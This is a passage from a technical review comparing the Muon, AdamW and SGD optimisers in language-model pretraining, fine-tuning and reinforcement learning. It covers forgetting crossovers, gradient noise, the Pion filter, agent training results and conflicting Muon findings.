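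Their models had 30 to 600 million weights and trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text. For each model size and amount of data, they tuned the learning rate of both optimisers and chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss. They fine-tuned it on four datasets over a wide range of learning rates and compared the frontiers, measuring forgetting by the loss on held-out web text.

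Muon gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW in every case. With little pretraining data, the Muon model also had the better frontier after fine-tuning, but with enough data the AdamW model overtook it. The table lists the number of pretraining tokens per weight at which AdamW first overtook Muon. A common rule for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per weight.

| Weights | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (maths) |
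|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The crossover came earlier for larger models. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as models grew, and the Muon model's extra forgetting during fine-tuning increased.

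The reversal also appeared when pretraining settings were chosen for the best frontier instead of the lowest loss. Mixing 10% to 30% web text into the fine-tuning data, or penalising changes to important weights, reduced forgetting and sometimes raised the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per weight. AdamW still led at large budgets, except on one dataset at the largest budget with the penalty.

Changing the fine-tuning optimiser didn't help the Muon models either. On GSM8K, with 60 million weights, fine-tuning with AdamW worked better at every budget for models pretrained with AdamW, while AdamW and Muon gave nearly the same frontier for models pretrained with Muon. This difference matches Zhao and colleagues' forgetting figures, but only partly supports optimiser-model consistency, which predicts that Muon models do better when fine-tuned with Muon.

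### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily fine-tuning can overturn a model's predictions. For one prediction, let $h$ be the gap between the correct token's logit and the average wrong one, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the wrong logits. The margin-to-spread ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{h}{\kappa}$$

If the correct logit is 5 and the wrong ones are 1, 2 and 3, the ratio is 3/0.82, or about 3.7. If the wrong ones are 0, 2 and 4, the average gap is still 3 but the ratio falls to 1.8, because one wrong answer is now close behind. When independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ hits every logit, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one is at least

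$$\frac{h^2}{h^2 + \kappa^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, this guarantees 77% in the first case and 66% in the second.

In the language models, Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones, as with the frontiers. The supporting theorem concerns a much simpler system, a single matrix that stores $N$ random facts in $d$ dimensions. After one training step, with $\gamma = N/d$, the ratio for plain gradient descent divided by the ratio for Muon is approximately

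$$\frac{3\pi}{8}\left(1 - \frac{9}{10\gamma}\right)$$

This quotient rises towards 1.18 as the number of facts per dimension grows, passing 1 at about six. But the theorem compares Muon with gradient descent, which nobody uses to pretrain language models. When Li and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a sign step, which is AdamW's first step, the quotient reached only 0.93 at 64 facts per dimension, so AdamW never overtook Muon.

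Their own noise experiments raise another difficulty. Adding random noise to the weights raised the Muon model's loss more than the AdamW model's at every model size and data budget, over almost the whole range of noise levels. This was true even at small budgets, where Muon had the higher margin-to-spread ratio and so should have been more robust. The ratio correlated well with robustness across 72 models (rank correlation 0.83), but it can rank two optimisers wrongly at the same budget. The simpler explanation, that Muon's head start shrinks while its extra forgetting grows, does not depend on this ratio.

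### Why Muon still led at 160 tokens per weight

Zhao and colleagues' larger runs used about 160 tokens per weight on models twice the size of Li and colleagues' largest. The Muon model scored 27.6 after SFT, and the best AdamW result was 22.0. If the trend in the crossovers had continued, AdamW would have been far ahead.

Li and colleagues' frontiers measure loss on web text directly, while forgetting lowers scores on Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks only if it makes the model answer incorrectly. A model could therefore forget more web text and still solve more problems. Zhao and colleagues also chose the learning rate with the lowest loss on held-out SFT data, at which the model has learned a lot. Li and colleagues' frontiers include gentler settings, where retention matters more.

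The data also differed. Li and colleagues pretrained only on web text, then fine-tuned on 20 million tokens from a single dataset. Zhao and colleagues included code and mathematical text in pretraining and used a broad SFT mixture, so their fine-tuning data was closer to their pretraining data. Li and colleagues don't expect the reversal for every kind of fine-tuning data, since training on data similar to the pretraining text amounts to more pretraining.

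Tuning may have favoured Muon in Zhao and colleagues' runs. They took AdamW's settings from an earlier search by other researchers, while Li and colleagues swept the learning rate at every size and budget. Muon's lead in pretraining loss grew from 0.048 at the smaller data budget to 0.064 at the larger one. Li and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which, with careful tuning, Muon's speed advantage shrank as data and models grew. The growing lead is therefore a reason to check AdamW's tuning, but it doesn't prove that the baseline was poorly tuned.

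Zhao and colleagues report forgetting after SFT only for the models trained on 24 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the 193-billion-token models over a full range of learning rates and scoring each result on web text and the benchmarks would show whether the AdamW model retains more even while it answers fewer questions correctly.

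## 2026: which optimiser reinforcement learning needs

The dispute over switching optimisers is mostly about SFT, where the examples are fixed and every token has a target. Reinforcement learning produces quite different gradients, and four papers from 2026 test which optimiser suits it. One finds that plain SGD does about as well as AdamW. The other three compare Muon with AdamW. Training with Muon collapses in one, Muon does better in another, and the two tie in the third.

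### Why the gradients are noisier

In on-policy training, the data change whenever the policy does. A right-or-wrong reward also provides little information, at most one bit per answer and only about half a bit if the model is right 90% of the time.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, measured the noise with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}(G)=\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[G]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert G-\mathbb{E}[G]\rVert^2}$$

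The ratio is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared distance of individual gradients from that average. Throughout training of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with AdamW, it was much lower under GRPO than under SFT.

They also derived how the two ratios should compare for the same number of answers of the same length:

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{SFT}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{GRPO}}}\approx\frac{\lVert\bar s\rVert^2}{p(1-p)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

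Here $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, $\bar s$ is the average gradient per token in SFT, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers. If $\Delta$ is a tenth as long as $\bar s$, the ratio for SFT is 400 times the ratio for reinforcement learning when the model solves half its problems, and about 1,100 times when it solves 90%. These figures are rough because the derivation assumes large groups of answers and tokens whose gradients vary independently. Clipping and the reuse of slightly outdated answers add more noise.

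### What momentum and adaptive rates contribute

In February 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues examined Adam's two running averages after 50 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B to write code. The square root of $v$, which sets each weight's learning rate, varied about 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in SFT. Momentum, the other average, pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the new gradient in SFT, with a cosine of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the cosine was −0.007, so past gradients were almost no help in predicting the next one. They inferred that both averages matter less in reinforcement learning than in SFT.

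Neither measurement is conclusive. If every gradient were 22 times smaller, $\sqrt v$ would vary 22 times less, but Adam would adjust the weights' relative learning rates just as much. During reinforcement learning, AdamW's effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt v$, still varied widely, from about 0.1 to 100, though for most weights it was between 1 and 10.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the low cosine to the changing data, but noise alone could produce it. Suppose every gradient is the same signal plus fresh noise with $k$ times the signal's squared length. With $\beta_1=0.9$, averaging cuts the squared noise to a nineteenth, so the cosine between the momentum and the new gradient is about

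$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+k)(1+k/19)}}$$

With $k=1{,}000$ this is 0.004, even though the data never change.

The training results are better evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues used GRPO to train three models on 35,000 mathematics problems and tested them with limits of about 3,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the average score across six mathematics and science tests.

| Model and token limit | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD | SGD with momentum |
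|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 27.9 |

SGD beat AdamW in five of the six rows, and RMSProp, which is AdamW without momentum, beat it in all six. Most of the margins are tiny. Two of the six tests are AIME mathematics contests with 30 problems each, so solving one more AIME problem raises the six-test average by 0.6 points.

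AIME also accounts for the one bad average, 47.1. SGD solved 7 and 6 of the 30 problems with momentum, compared with 17 and 13 without it. With the longer token limit, the model trained with momentum solved 18 and 16, so it may often have run out of tokens before reaching an answer under the shorter limit. On the other four tests, SGD's average was slightly higher with momentum, but only because of a better score on one of them. The 47.1 is therefore weaker evidence against momentum than it seems.

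Trained on programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.7 points higher on its first attempt with SGD than with AdamW, averaged over four tests. With ten attempts, the gap was 1.6 points. The two optimisers performed about equally with PPO. In a 500-step run on puzzles that grew harder as the model improved, AdamW finished 0.6 or 1.5 points ahead, depending on the token limit.

The tuning favoured the other optimisers over AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues kept AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but tried five rates for SGD, three for SGD with momentum and two for RMSProp. SGD worked at 0.1 and at 1, did poorly at 0.01 and failed at 10. AdamW divides the gradient by $\sqrt v$, and because the gradients here are very small, this gives it effective rates of 1 to 10. SGD doesn't do this division, so its rate of 0.1 is low by comparison, although it is far larger than $10^{-6}$.

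SGD saves memory regardless of small differences in scores, because it needs neither of Adam's running averages. Together these take 8 bytes per weight, or 13.6 GB for Qwen3-1.7B. The measured saving was 15.7 GB because the software also needed less space for communication between processors.

### How few weights change

Training with AdamW changed between 8% and 13% of the weights in the Qwen models, while training with SGD changed almost none. Mukherjee and colleagues give the SGD share as under 0.02% in their abstract and as 0.02% to 0.46% in their introduction, while their detailed GRPO results range from 0.01% to 0.16%.

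These figures depend on what counts as a change. A weight counted as changed only if it moved by more than 0.00001, and the models used a 16-bit number format with wide gaps between values. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different one. AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would need about 60 full steps in the same direction to move a weight that far.

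SGD's steps were usually much shorter than AdamW's. If a weight's gradient has a typical size of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a random sign at each step, 270 steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 move the weight by about 0.0000008, less than a tenth of the cutoff. AdamW moves it by about 0.000016. So under SGD, only weights with unusually large or consistent gradients count as changed. The results for the other optimisers are consistent with this. SGD with momentum changed as few weights as SGD, and RMSProp changed slightly more than AdamW.

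Earlier work had found unusual weight changes with AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often changes only 5% to 20% of a model's weights, far fewer than SFT. Zhu and colleagues found the same year that the changes mostly avoid a matrix's principal directions, which are the ones it stretches most, and hardly alter its singular values. Both findings suggest that reinforcement learning makes small adjustments to abilities the model already has, but neither shows that the unchanged weights could have been frozen in advance, because nobody knew which ones they would be.

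### Muon's collapse and the Pion filter

Muon gives every direction in a weight matrix's update about the same strength. Fan and colleagues argue that this is harmful when most directions are noise. If the momentum matrix has one useful direction with a singular value of 1 and 99 noisy ones at 0.05, the useful direction accounts for 80% of the sum of the squared singular values. After Muon sets all 100 singular values to 1, it accounts for 1%.

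A comparison of Muon with AdamW covered eight settings, combining two algorithms (GRPO and a variant called GMPO), two models (Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B) and two sets of mathematics problems. AdamW improved the models, but with Muon accuracy fell to nearly zero in all eight settings.

Their remedy, Pion, keeps Muon's five iterations but changes the polynomials, so that large singular values go to 1 and small ones to 0. A promotion step raises all the values, and a suppression step then separates them:

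$$f_{\text{promote}}(s)=1.875s-1.25s^3+0.375s^5,\qquad f_{\text{suppress}}(s)=2.5s^3-1.5s^5$$

Suppression leaves 1 unchanged. It pushes values above 0.816 up towards 1 and lower ones down towards 0. The trainer chooses how to divide the five steps, and Fan and colleagues got the best results with at least three of suppression. With two of promotion and three of suppression, the results are:

| Singular value at the start | After Muon's five iterations | After Pion's five iterations |
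|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.00000002 |

For reinforcement learning, Pion also filters each attention head separately. Heads are parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, and pretraining leaves them with weights of quite different sizes. Pion did worse than AdamW until per-head filtering was added, after which it learned faster than AdamW in all eight settings. Muon still failed when applied to each head separately.

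Pion changes the length of the steps as well as their direction. Muon and Pion both first scale the matrix so that its squared singular values sum to 1. With the split in the table, the cutoff is about 0.296, so at most 11 singular values can exceed it. Muon's step for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 2,048 directions of similar strength, so at the same learning rate it can be more than ten times as long as Pion's. Shorter steps alone might therefore have prevented the collapse.

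Fan and colleagues tried to isolate the filter's effect by reversing it, keeping weak directions and damping strong ones. The model didn't learn, which supports their view that the strong directions contain the useful signal. But its accuracy stayed at the starting level instead of collapsing. If amplified noise were enough to destroy the policy, the reversed filter should have destroyed it too, unless it amplified the noise less than Muon does.

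### Muon in agent training

In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to act over many steps. Their main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the model types commands, such as one to pick up an object, and is rewarded if it completes the task within 50 steps. They used GRPO and two methods that give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same situation during different attempts, and GraphGPO estimates how much closer each action brought the model to the goal.

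The table shows how many percentage points Muon gained over AdamW at $10^{-6}$ in the success rate late in training. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and each figure is an average over five seeds.

| | Muon at $10^{-5}$ | Muon at $3\times10^{-5}$ | 95% interval at $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +11.0 | −3.4 to 25.4 |
| GiGPO | +2.7 | +23.7 | 3.5 to 43.9 |
| GraphGPO | +12.3 | +11.0 | 3.4 to 18.7 |

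The intervals are wide, but the direction is consistent. A test across all 15 pairs of runs at the higher rate gave $p=0.001$, which corresponds to Muon doing better in 14 of them.

Much of this gain depends on larger steps. At the higher rate, Muon's updates to the matrices it trained were 3.53 times the size of AdamW's. In one GiGPO comparison, the success rate late in training was 38.4% with AdamW and 65.6% with Muon. When Ruan and colleagues rescaled Muon's updates to 0.8 times the size of AdamW's, the success rate was 25.5%. The rescaling also changed the balance between layers, so the result doesn't fully isolate the effect of step size.

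With its learning rate raised to $3\times10^{-6}$, which gives steps nearly as large as Muon's, AdamW was competitive under GiGPO but erratic. At $5\times10^{-6}$ and above, its success rate fell nearly to zero. Muon's advantage on the small model therefore seems to be that it stays stable with larger steps.

Muon's advantage nearly vanished on a larger model. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GraphGPO, its success rate late in training was 94.0% with AdamW at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and 93.6% with Muon at its higher learning rate. Muon first reached 75% success after 30 updates and AdamW after 40. At its default learning rate, AdamW took 65 updates, so a comparison without tuning would have made Muon look more than twice as fast.

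The largest difference was on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the share of tasks completed exactly was 0.8% with AdamW and 68.9% with Muon. The AdamW baseline used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and learned almost nothing, so a different rate might have closed much of this gap too.

### Tuned learning rates on mathematics

Zhao and colleagues included GRPO in their October 2026 study of switching optimisers. They chose separate learning rates for AdamW and Muon and ran each optimiser with three seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500.

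| Starting model | Before GRPO | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weights, pretrained with AdamW | 4.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 1.2 billion weights, pretrained with Muon | 8.4 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

The differences between optimisers are smaller than the variation between seeds, and matching the pretraining optimiser gave no benefit. Muon's best learning rates were two to four times AdamW's, although the researchers had scaled its updates to be about the same size. The last row also helps interpret the SGD results, because Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in almost the same way. Their model scored 82.6% on this test with SGD, so it probably did learn a great deal even though SGD changed very few of its weights.

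Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting. The loss on pretraining text rose by 0.008 to 0.040 in the 1.2-billion-weight models, whereas SFT had raised it by at least 0.36 in similar models with less pretraining. Average scores on six other tests changed by less than a point. In all four models that Zhao and colleagues trained with GRPO, including Qwen3-4B, the optimiser that produced the lower KL divergence (with the starting model as the first argument) also caused less forgetting. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting less well, so it is doubtful that sparse updates alone explain why reinforcement learning causes so little of it.

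### Why the Muon results conflict

The three comparisons used different scaling rules for Muon, so their learning rates are hard to compare. The fourth row of the table shows how large a typical entry of Muon's update would be for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix.

| | Fan and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics | Household tasks and shopping | Mathematics |
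| Muon's scaling factor | None in the published formula | $\sqrt{\max(1,\text{rows}/\text{columns})}$ | $0.2\sqrt{\max(\text{rows},\text{columns})}$ |
| Muon's learning rate | $10^{-6}$, same as AdamW | $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ | Tuned separately |
| Typical entry of Muon's update | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $7\times10^{-7}$ at the higher rate | 0.2 times the learning rate |
| Seeds | Not in the list of settings | Five in the main comparisons | Three |
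| Muon against AdamW | Collapse | Gain, smaller after tuning | No clear difference |

The gain and the tie are compatible. Muon tolerates larger steps, which helps most when AdamW's learning rate is too low for the task, and tuning AdamW removes much of the difference.

The collapse is harder to explain. Fan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics, using 1,024 answers per step and a limit of about 3,000 tokens, so their gradients should have been similarly noisy. Zhao and colleagues also applied Muon to all attention heads together, so ignoring the differences between heads doesn't always cause collapse. Giving all directions similar strength doesn't always cause it either, since Ruan and colleagues confirmed that Muon did this in successful runs. Bad luck with seeds is also unlikely to explain eight collapses out of eight.

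The published settings imply that the steps were small, although excessively large steps would be the obvious explanation. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with no scaling factor, 80 Muon steps could change how far a matrix stretches any input by only about 0.0001, which seems too little to destroy a model's ability to do mathematics. The code may therefore scale the updates in a way that the formula leaves out, or something else in the training may have gone wrong. Repeating the experiment with several learning rates and recording the size of the applied updates would probably identify the cause.

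The KL penalty could also contribute to the difference. The GRPO objective that Fan and colleagues give has no KL penalty, while Ruan and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 and Zhao and colleagues used 0.001. A weight of 0.001 is so low that the penalty probably didn't cause the difference on its own.

For now, the tuned comparison is better evidence of how well Muon can perform on mathematics. The collapse is still a good reason to do a short trial run before replacing AdamW with Muon at the same learning rate.

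### Rewards learned from people

All four papers use automatic rewards for outcomes such as a correct final answer, a passed test or a completed task. A reward model trained on human preferences would change the problem.

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If a reward model scores four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if two wrong answers had scored 0 and two right answers had scored 1. Differences that small may be mostly error in the reward model, which would add further noise to the gradient. An optimiser that copes with noisy right-or-wrong rewards might therefore not work well with reward-model scores.

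Over-optimisation also makes optimisers harder to compare, because the one that reaches a higher learned reward may not produce a better model. Muon's larger steps could lead to over-optimisation sooner, and SGD's small steps might produce a model that earns less reward but gives better answers. In a fair test, people would judge answers from models trained with each optimiser at several levels of KL divergence from the reference model.
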